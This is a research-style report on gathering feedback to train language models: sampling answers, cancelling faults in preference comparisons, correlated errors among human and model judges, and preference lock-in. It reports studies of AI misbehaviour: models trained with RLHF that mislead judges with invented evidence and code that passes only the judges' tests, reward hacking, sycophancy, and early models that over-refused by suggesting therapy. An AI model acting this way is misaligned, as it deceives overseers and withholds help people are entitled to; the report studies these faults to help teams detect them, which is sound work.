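Teams now normally collect feedback on recent outputs, though less strictly than in DAgger, since the outputs can come from a model closely related to the one being trained. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, according to Lambert. However, vendors schedule work weeks ahead, and a batch may go stale if the team isn't ready to use it when it arrives. The share of preference data that comes from people is not public for the newest models.

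*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sampling four to eight answers per prompt, at several randomness settings and from more than one model, because a choice between near-identical answers is uninformative.

### Faults that cancel in a comparison

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

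P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If answers A and B have scores of 2 and 1, a judge prefers A 73% of the time. Suppose both answers state a guess as a fact, and that this fault should lower each score by 5 points. The scores become −3 and −4, but the difference is still 1, so the probability is still 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. The preference data therefore can't show whether either answer was good. A judge may notice the fault in both answers and object to it strongly, but a choice between them doesn't record the objection.

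Cancelling gets worse as a fault spreads. A comparison can correct the fault only if one answer has it and the other doesn't. If a share q of answers has the fault, and two answers to a prompt are independent, the share of such pairs is 2q(1 − q). In the earlier hedging example, 60 of 100 answers contained a hedge after SFT, so the judge would have had a choice between a hedged answer and a flat one in about 48% of pairs. Once the model hedges in only 6 of 100 answers, that share falls to 11%, and both answers are flat in 88% of pairs.

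A developer can deliberately restore the contrast. Lambert describes how to do this for instructions that a program can check, such as starting every sentence with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the instruction and once without it, then pairs the results. The same technique would work for a rule in the source text, such as saying when it is unsure. The developer would remind the model of the rule before one answer but not the other. Each pair in which the reminder worked would then test the rule.

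### *Value Drifts* and the missing contrast

The most detailed study of this problem, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), tracked the opinions models expressed during training. It followed two sizes each of the open models Llama 3 and Qwen3 through SFT and then preference training, testing them at intervals with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%.

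They used two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. A magnitude of 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09 would mean that a stance became 38 percentage points more likely, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of the stage.

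Those were the actual figures for neutral answers about immigration when the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers, neutral answers hardly increased and supportive ones rose by 0.15. The models had largely taken on the stances of their training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, many of them refusals, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. This counts as drift in this report because nobody chose the opinions, and developers normally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions.

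Preference training then did little to change them. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets, one of AI ratings (UltraFeedback) and one of human comparisons (published by Bai and colleagues). They tried three training methods: PPO, the usual reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty; DPO, which trains the model directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model; and SimPO, a simpler variant that also drops the reference model. They describe the drift as minimal, which slightly overstates their case. On climate change, SimPO with UltraFeedback raised supportive answers by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised them on immigration. But most of the changes were much smaller.

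In most pairs in the datasets, the chosen and rejected answers took almost the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. This may explain the result, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' reward scores, so the stance they share cancels out.

To test this, the researchers made their own preference pairs for 9,453 prompts. For each prompt, a large model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data, the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer was. The table gives the change in the probability of the preferred stance for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

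| Training method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference training can overturn what SFT has taught if there is enough contrast, but contrast doesn't guarantee it. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. The comparison between methods is imperfect, however, because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two.

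The study also used fixed collections of answers from other models, so it doesn't directly show what fresh comparisons of a model's own answers would do. Two answers from one model may well differ even less in stance. And a political stance is a fault only if the source text makes it one.

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a similar result at full production scale. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and SFT, then compared them with the released versions. The scores were very similar on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on tasks. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families or future Gemini models. For the models they tested, a team looking for the source of a safety fault would do well to examine the SFT data before collecting more preference comparisons.

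### How many answers to read

Even the right kind of judgement is no use if the fault never comes up. If a share p of answers contains a fault, the chance that n independent answers include at least one example is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is close to 3/p when p is small. A fault in 0.4% of answers needs 748 of them, or about 750.

| Share of answers with the fault | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
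|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

By the same formula, if judges read 750 answers and find nothing wrong, the fault could still affect up to about 0.4% of answers. In a product that gives 100 million answers a day, that would be up to about 400,000 faulty ones.

In practice, 750 answers is a minimum. A judge who recognises the fault only half the time needs to read about 1,500. One example is also easy to dismiss as a fluke, and the team needs about 3,900 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten. The answers must be independent. If the model always goes wrong on 0.4% of prompts and never on the rest, the team needs 748 different prompts, and reading five answers to each doesn't reduce that number. Ordinary prompts, however many, won't reveal a fault that appears only in special contexts.

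### Red-teaming and targeted sampling

Raising reach by reading more answers at random takes a lot of work. A team can instead look where faults are more common, or try to provoke them.

Models' failures often cluster in particular subjects. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 26,000 clinician comparisons of answers from 13 language models, and separate grades for each answer. The clinicians found a harmful or inaccurate answer in 89.9% of cases that involved reading an electrocardiogram, but almost never in general surgery or endocrinology. If clinicians reviewed a random sample across all specialties, they would spend much of their time on subjects where the models had few problems.

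Targeting can greatly reduce the number of answers people need to review. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins into metaphors and found that one optional personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 27 times the average rate. If a fault with an overall rate of 0.4% clustered as strongly, it would affect 10.7% of answers in that setting. Reviewing 27 of those answers would give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, which would take 748 answers drawn at random.

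But someone first has to suspect the right setting, perhaps because of complaints or an automated search of logs. A team that looked only there would miss a third of the cases. Outside the setting the rate would be about 0.14%, and finding one example would take nearly 2,200 answers. Targeted samples also need weighting to give an overall rate. If half the answers came from the setting and half from elsewhere, 5.4% of the sample would contain the fault, although the true rate is 0.4%.

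Red-teaming can reveal serious faults that ordinary users would rarely trigger, but the resulting failure rate depends on the red-teamers' skill as well as the model's behaviour.

Which replies red-teamers choose matters as much as what prompts they write. Bai and colleagues asked theirs to pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn, so that the conversation would become more harmful. This explored the model's weaknesses well but made poor training data. As the conversations got worse, the data included no skilful replies to harmful requests. The model could learn from it only what to avoid, and refusing was the easiest way to do that. Some early versions of the model suggested therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues recommended that red-teamers mostly choose the better reply instead.

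### The choices in order

Most of the answers people judge should come from the latest model, since only its answers contain all the drift so far. A smaller set from the version before the last training stage, on the same prompts, is also worth including, because without it a team can't tell whether that stage caused a fault. If the latest model has almost stopped hedging, the earlier version may still hedge often enough to let judges choose between hedged and unhedged answers. Older comparisons remain useful for training, as in DAgger and in Anthropic's mixture, but they can't reveal a fault that appeared after people made them.

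To estimate how often the model breaks a rule, the team needs a random sample of real use, large enough to catch the rarest fault the team cares about. To find unknown faults or collect training examples, it should spend more of its budget on adversarial prompts and settings where it suspects problems. The team should record results from the two sets separately. Otherwise, if red-teamers find more faults because they have become more inventive, or fewer because they are tired, the team can mistake the difference for a change in the model.

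Comparing answers is quick and suits qualities, such as clarity, that are hard to score on a scale. But when the feedback concerns a rule in the source text, a judge should grade each answer separately. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, the model that clinicians preferred most, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, received a failing grade for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings and for accuracy in 18.4%. DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third, failed on harmlessness in 5.0% and on accuracy in 3.3%. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures can't rank them by safety, but they show that a model can win many comparisons and still fail often.

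A team can collect both grades and a comparison for the same pair of answers. Before ranking the models, Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's preference if the clinician had graded the preferred answer lower for harmlessness or accuracy. When both answers fail, reversal can't help, but the team can see from the grades that it should get a better answer from somewhere else instead of training the model towards the less bad of the two.

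## Choosing judges who do not share the model's errors

Good sampling shows judges the model's faults, but they still have to recognise them. Teams often show each answer to several judges and treat agreement as a sign that the judges are right. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose n judges mark the same answers, and let ρ be the average correlation between one judge's errors and another's. It is 0 if a mistake by one judge makes the same mistake by another no more likely, and 1 if they always err together. The effective number of judges is

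n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A panel's effective size is the number of independent judges whose average would be as steady as the panel's. If the correlation between judges, ρ, is 0.3, 100 judges have an effective size of 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Ten judges with the same correlation have an effective size of 2.7, so the other 90 add only about half a judge. No panel with this correlation can have an effective size above 1/ρ, or 3.33.

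More labels reduce noise, because independent errors cancel out, but they don't correct a bias that the judges share. Suppose the raters in the hedging example decide separately, and each has a 55% chance of choosing the unhedged answer where the source text requires a hedge. The majority of 101 raters would be wrong about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 raters 99.9% of the time. If each rater instead had a 55% chance of being right, the majority of 1,001 would be right 99.9% of the time, which is the case Condorcet described in his jury theorem of 1785.

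In this example ρ is zero because the raters share a lean but otherwise choose by chance. Judges can therefore have a low correlation with one another and still share the model's errors. Measuring the shared error, c, requires comparing the judges' standard with the model's drift, which a team can do only on answers whose correct rating it already knows.

People seem to make more varied mistakes than models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that ten people judging whether one sentence follows from another are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This estimate is too high because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make counted as correct.

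### Answers that training has made persuasive

An answer can earn a high rating by being right or by seeming right, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards both. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects judges, using two small models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems.

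The question-answering model was trained against either a task-specific reward model, based on people's judgements of similar arguments, or a general one, based on public comparisons of chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer or program was produced before or after the training.

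| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of them more. Judges choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the judges' own tests. One of its programs passed every test the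 judge had written but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models did become more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems. The reward models for question answering never saw the story. The model being trained saw so little of it that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the text it was given, so it could hardly learn anything except how to sound right. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were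 cut short.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer base model and giving the full story to both the model and its reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it stayed close to chance when they used the newer base model with shortened stories. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the full story on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check long documents.

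The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about normal training, and probably overstate the effect. They are still good evidence about judges, because real people approved those wrong answers. The judges had the story on screen, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, far more than most people can read in three minutes.

The remedy is to give judges the evidence that settles the question and enough time to use it. For a program, that means the full set of tests, including some not used in training. Two easy tests were also an objective check, but the model learned to pass them without solving the problem. For a factual answer, someone can look up the fact before a rater considers the style. For a rule of conduct, the judge needs both the source text and the facts of the case. For example, a rater can't do much with the rule "say when you are unsure" without knowing whether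 the model had good grounds for its answer.

### Judges who start from a suggestion

To save time, a team may show judges a label that a machine has proposed and ask them whether it is right. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,784 people, who checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so they could plant errors.

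Each person checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for some people and all wrong for others. The researchers scored only the remaining seven, four of which contained an error. They also varied whether people had to enter the right figure when they rejected a suggestion, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would receive a bonus.

People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which figures count, although those rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. One table had a correct suggestion that took specialist knowledge to recognise as correct, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

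Drift from a source text usually resembles the errors that people caught least often, where the answer reads well and contains no careless slips but breaks a written rule. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that showing judges the source text won't help much unless they also understand how to apply it. That is a reason to hire experts for specialist subjects, though the experiment did not compare experts with other people. Expertise isn't a complete remedy, since the clinicians studied by Elhassan and colleagues often preferred answers they had themselves graded as unsafe or inaccurate.

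People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. A person's attitude to AI predicted performance best. People who liked AI missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. More than half of the participants had not taken the attitude survey, and they performed like those who liked AI. A team that recruits ordinary online workers should probably expect similar performance.

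Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic when people corrected machine labels and more random when they labeled from scratch. Random errors are the kind that extra judges can average out. Beck and colleagues also warn that some studies have measured the quality of corrected labels by how much people agree, which is misleading when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

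A team can keep suggestions from influencing judges by having the judges record their own view before seeing any suggestion. If that is too expensive for every answer, the team can do it for a random tenth. If judges reject 30% of answers when they work alone but 15% when they see an approving suggestion first, the suggestions are changing their judgements. The team then has to check a sample of the disputed answers to find out which judgements were right.

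### When the judges are models

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheap and fast. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

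Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to mark the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Using models from several companies doesn't stop the judges from sharing errors. Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families had an average error correlation of 0.39, making it equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

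*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared newer models with small open ones on 400 pairs of answers where the better one was already known.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
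| Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel of three leading models was the most accurate, but its votes contained only as much independent information as those of 1.4 independent judges. The leading models' errors had little in common with those of the small models, so mixing the two kinds raised this effective number of judges, though it slightly lowered the accuracy of the majority vote. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three leading models. A team should not choose a panel by the effective number alone.

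Specialised judges may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with specialised decision models from two vendors, and reports that the two kinds of judge make some of the same errors. Shared training, unstated conventions in the marking scheme and disagreement among the human raters could each explain this, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

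Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, worked out what happens when a team keeps asking such judges for another opinion. Let w be the strength of a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, and d the push of a shared bias towards a label that someone has already given. In their model, the chance that the judge supports the label is

- σ(w) if the label is correct and the bias is absent;
- σ(−w + d) if the label is wrong and the bias is present,

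where σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)). If w is 1 and d is 2, both chances are 73%. The judge is just as likely to approve the wrong label as the right one, and further reviews can't tell the two cases apart.

A team that ignores the bias will still become more and more confident. If it starts from even odds, seven approvals in ten reviews would lead it to conclude that the label is 98% likely to be correct. A team that allows for a one-in-five chance of the bias would settle at 80% after enough reviews. To become more confident than that, it needs evidence that the bias affects differently. Asking reviewers for a fresh label instead of a verdict on the existing one can provide this, unless the bias distorts the new label just as much.

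Yang and colleagues tried the method on 40 factual claims, eight of which began with a wrong label. For each claim they wrote a background account, which could be misleading. Two Qwen models read the account, and one reviewed the label while the other proposed a new one. A DeepSeek model acted as arbiter and had to find its own evidence without seeing the account. For a claim about the publication date of *The Hobbit*, the account gave a date one day too late. The label was correct at first, but both Qwen models followed the account and supported the wrong label, and the arbiter then restored the right one.

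The full method made no errors on the 40 claims, and a version that ignored shared bias made one, a difference too small to mean much. A simple fixed rule of getting a new label and calling in the arbiter if it differed from the old one also made no errors, but it cost 44% more. The accuracy therefore probably came from the arbiter's separate evidence, and the mathematics mainly saved money. All the judges in this test were models, but a team can do the same with people by not showing the second judge the first one's verdict or notes.

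### When the model supplies its own signal

Shared error should be greatest when a model learns from its own judgement. Consistency training does this without human labels, by rewarding a model for giving similar answers when the prompt wording or sampling method changes. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on open models they had first trained to misbehave in a known way.

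The results were more mixed than in the simple recursion, where a judge who shares all of the model's drift leaves it in place. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell in 63% of runs. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broader bad behaviour, fell in 72%. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, fell in only 25%. One method cut reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19.

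Africa and Mani's explanation is that sycophancy is a stable habit. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely. Checking a model only against itself creates no pressure to remove a fault that appears every time.

Agreement is only part of the explanation, though. When Africa and Mani retrained models on their own most likely answers, without selecting among them, reward hacking still fell by 7 points on average and sycophancy hardly changed. Retraining on the model's own text therefore seems to explain much of the drop in reward hacking, while selecting or refining answers made sycophancy worse. Using an outside reward model to choose the answers produced the same pattern, so a separate automated scorer was not independent enough to help.

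Earlier human feedback seemed to protect the models. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama but barely changed in versions that had already been instruction-tuned. Because the researchers created the faults deliberately and models did much of the grading, the figures may not apply to faults that arise by accident.

In the sycophancy test, users proposed a wrong greatest common divisor for two numbers, and the faulty model agreed. A few lines of code could have calculated the right answer and caught every such mistake. When the answer can't be calculated, someone outside the loop has to check it against the source text.

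### AI help that informs and AI help that persuades

A model can also assist a human judge, for example by writing a critique of the answer, proposing test cases or splitting a long task into parts. Such help makes the judge more accurate only if it tends to differ between good and bad answers and gives the judge something to check.

In Yang and colleagues' analysis of existing data sets, further opinions from a model supported the first choice on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong. A judge who took that support as confirmation would have become more confident but no more accurate. On a set of relevance ratings, by contrast, support was about 17 percentage points higher for correct labels, so it was informative, but the replacement labels contained more errors than the original ones. Low support from a model can be a good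 reason for a person to recheck a label, even when the model's own answer is not a good replacement.

The question-answering models that Wen and colleagues trained gave judges a persuasive argument for each answer, sometimes with invented quotations. A useful critique instead identifies a particular fault and where it occurs, such as "the story gives a different date in the fourth paragraph", so that the judge can check it. A judge who is told only that the answer is well reasoned can do little but trust that assessment. Wen and colleagues noted that most studies of AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, where judges need help most.

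Suppose judges working alone accept 40 of 100 faulty answers and 90 of 100 sound ones, so they are right 75% of the time. With a first assistant, which points to specific faults, they accept 20 faulty answers and 88 sound ones, and accuracy rises to 84%. With a second, which praises nearly everything, they accept 60 faulty answers and 97 sound ones, and accuracy falls to 68.5%. A team that measured only how many sound answers judges accepted would choose the second assistant.

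If judges decide once before reading the critique and again afterwards, the team can count how many wrong judgements the critique corrected and how many right ones it changed to wrong ones. The team can't do this if judges see the critique from the start.

### Testing judges on planted faults

Before a round of feedback, a team can find out whether its judges notice the fault it suspects. For the rule about uncertainty, the test could work like this:

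1. Collect 300 questions on which the model has good reason to be unsure, each with an answer that says so and is otherwise sound.
2. In 100 of the answers, remove the hedge and change nothing else.
3. In another 100, keep the hedge and plant an unrelated fault of similar difficulty, such as a wrong figure that the judge can look up.
4. Leave the last 100 as they are, and mix all 300 into the judges' normal work, with the usual instructions and time limits.
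5. Work out separately how often judges object to the missing hedges, the unrelated faults and the sound answers.

The unrelated faults show whether judges are paying attention, and the sound answers show whether they object to everything. If judges catch 80% of the wrong figures but only 35% of the missing hedges, carelessness is unlikely to be the reason. With 100 answers of each kind, the margin of error on the 35% is about 9 percentage points.

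That margin depends on the number of answers, not the number of votes. Ten judges marking 100 answers produce 1,000 votes, but they may all misjudge the same answers. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which 1,000 votes from ten models showed a statistically significant difference when they counted each vote separately, but not when they counted each pair of answers once. In one category of questions, counting by pair changed the conclusion in 28% of their comparisons.

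For faults such as flattery, where nobody can look up the right answer, the team can create a case with a known answer. It can add a serious flaw to a business plan, then write one reply that points out the flaw and another that praises the plan. Because the team added the flaw itself, it knows that the first reply is better.

A low score shows that the judges overlook the fault, but not whether they learned to overlook it from the model. To estimate how much of their bias comes from the model, the team can write several versions of each answer, from level 0, the wording the source text calls for, to level 4, the current model's wording. Suppose that, on average, newcomers rate level 0.5 best and people who have worked with the model for months rate level 2 best. In the recursion, the judges' own bias, b, is then 0.5, and the shared error, c, is (2 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.38. This estimate is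 rough because the two groups may differ in other ways and the regular judges' taste may still be changing.

Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on their own models, whose misleading answers had developed during training. A team should add real faults to the set as it finds them, preferably in the current model's words, and treat a good score on planted ones as an upper limit.

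If the judges do badly, a more sophisticated way of combining their votes is unlikely to fix the problem. Kohli tested established methods of weighting the votes of a panel of models. Even with access to the correct answers, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The team would do better to change who judges the suspected fault, or what they can check before deciding, and then repeat the test with new answers.

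## Keeping the standard fixed from round to round

Judges keep using the models they judge, so a panel that passes a test on planted faults this month may fail it next year. The recursion treated the shared error, c, as constant. If judges' tastes shift with the model, c rises from round to round, and comparing each model with the previous one may not reveal the problem.

### Judgement shifts with exposure

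Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a loop from people to a model and back to people. Fifty people glanced at sets of 12 faces and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on otherwise accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it showed the same bias, but when they trained it on random labels with that bias, it answered "more sad" every time.

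New participants then judged each set, saw the classifier's answer, and could change theirs. Among their first answers, the share of "more sad" rose from 49.9% before any exposure to the classifier to an average of 56.3% during exposure, and reached 61.4% in the last block. Another group saw other people's answers instead and showed no significant change.

Exposure can also improve judgement. In a separate experiment with moving dots, an accurate program made people's own estimates more accurate. A biased program shifted their judgement just as much, but people thought it had influenced them less. A team therefore can't find out by asking its judges whether a model has affected them.

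The effect may be brief, though Glickman and Sharot did not test how long it lasts. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed AI-written text. The conversations moved people's reported values towards personal interests and away from social ones, but the difference had almost vanished by the next task, which involved no AI. A judge who uses an assistant all day may not get that break from AI.

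Over longer periods, what people say they want seems fairly stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had described in 2023 how an AI should behave. The share of the group using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% by 2025, yet 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. Seeing the old text first probably encouraged agreement, and 46.8% edited it, though usually only a little.

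The same people rated answers by a different standard from the one they stated. Among answers of equal length, each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. The study doesn't show whether this preference for sycophancy had grown since 2023, but it does show that people can state a stable standard without choosing by it.

### A model in which tastes and outputs move together

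*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when such shifts repeat over many rounds. In the paper's model, each answer has features, such as length or hedging, and people's current preferences give every feature a weight. An answer's reward, r, measures how well its features match those weights, from −1 to 1.

In each round, people see K answers from the current model and choose one. The chance that they choose answer i is

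P(i) = e^(τ·r(i)) / (e^(τ·r(1)) + … + e^(τ·r(K))).

The number τ sets how reliably people choose the answer with the higher reward. With two answers and τ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If one answer's reward is 1 point higher, people pick it 73% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% of the time at τ = 5.

The developer trains the next model on a mixture of chosen answers and reference data, a fixed body of data from outside the loop. If p(t, x) is the share of answers of kind x in round t, then

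p(t+1, x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p(t, x) × H(t, x).

Here η is the share of the training data that comes from people's choices, p_ref(x) is the share of kind x in the reference data, and H is the factor by which people's choices multiply the share of x. When people choose among very many candidates, H is e^(τ·r(x)) divided by its average over all the model's answers.

Finally, people's preferences, w, move towards the average features of the new model's answers, m:

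w(t+1) = (1 − a) × w(t) + a × m(t+1).

The adaptation rate, a, is the share of the gap that people close in each round. At a rate of 0.1 they close half of it in about 7 rounds, and at 0.01 in about 69. If the model stopped changing, any rate above zero would eventually bring their preferences fully into line with its answers (c would reach 1 in the recursion), and the rate would only affect how long that took.

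### Choosing alone leads to lock-in

Suppose that preferences are fixed for now, and that a model answers flatly on 60 of the 100 questions it is unsure about and hedges on the rest. People slightly prefer flat answers, choosing them over hedged ones in 62% of pairs. If people choose among very many candidate answers and the developer trains only on their choices, each round multiplies the odds of a flat answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Over five rounds, the share of flat answers rises from 60% to 71%, 80%, 87%, 92% and 94.8%.

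With fixed preferences, flat answers would eventually take over even from a share of 1%, but when preferences move, the starting share can decide the outcome. Suppose that people are indifferent at first, flat and hedged answers have no features in common, τ is 1, and people close a fifth of the gap in each round. If the model starts with 60 flat answers in 100, it gives more than 90 after ten rounds, only because people saw more flat answers and came to like them. If it had started with 40, the same people would have ended up choosing hedged answers.

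Wei and colleagues prove that a kind of answer with distinctive features takes over completely if it starts far enough ahead in both the model's output and people's preferences. For answers with nothing in common, the proof requires the winner to start with more than 87.5% of the output. In their simulations, a much smaller starting share was enough. An image model that started with about 10% aeroplanes produced more than 95% aeroplanes within 20 rounds when the simulated users initially wanted only aeroplanes, and cats took over when the users initially wanted cats.

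The new choices people make in each round of this loop drive the lock-in. A team in this position could collect thousands of fresh judgements per round, see approval rise, and still be moving away from its source text.

### What reference data do

Now suppose that the developer in the fixed-preference example mixes in reference answers that all hedge, as the source text requires. People keep their slight preference for flat answers. The equation then gives these long-run results:

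| Share of reference data | Flat answers in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 40% | 0% |

Wei and colleagues prove that when preferences also change, a large enough share of reference data leads to a single stable outcome, regardless of how the model and its users started. This happens because the reference data are the only part of the loop that doesn't follow the model. Judges can provide some of the same stability if they check each answer against the source text, which keeps part of their standard fixed, but not if they choose whatever they currently like.

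The KL penalty is not a substitute, because its reference model usually drifts too, from one stage to the next.

### How much reference data is enough

The theorem guarantees a single outcome if η × (Lp + 2Lw) is below 1, where

Lp = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and Lw = 2τ × e^(4τ).

These constants limit how far a small change in the model or in people's preferences can alter the next round. At τ = 1 they are about 139 and 109, so the bracket comes to 357. At most 0.28% of the training data could then come from people's choices, and the rest would have to be reference data. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, the theorem allows only about one example in ten billion to come from people's choices.

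The experiments used far less reference data than that. With 90%, the image model's output stayed close to an even mix of the ten classes, whether the simulated users first wanted aeroplanes or cats. With 50%, aeroplanes levelled off at about half of the output, and with 20% the output was only slightly less concentrated than with none. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

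However, the experiments are a weak test of changing preferences. The adaptation rate was 0.01, so after 20 rounds the users' initial preferences still had 82% of their original weight. The simulated users also chose kinds of images and news stories by a fixed formula, and none of the experiments concerned a rule of conduct.

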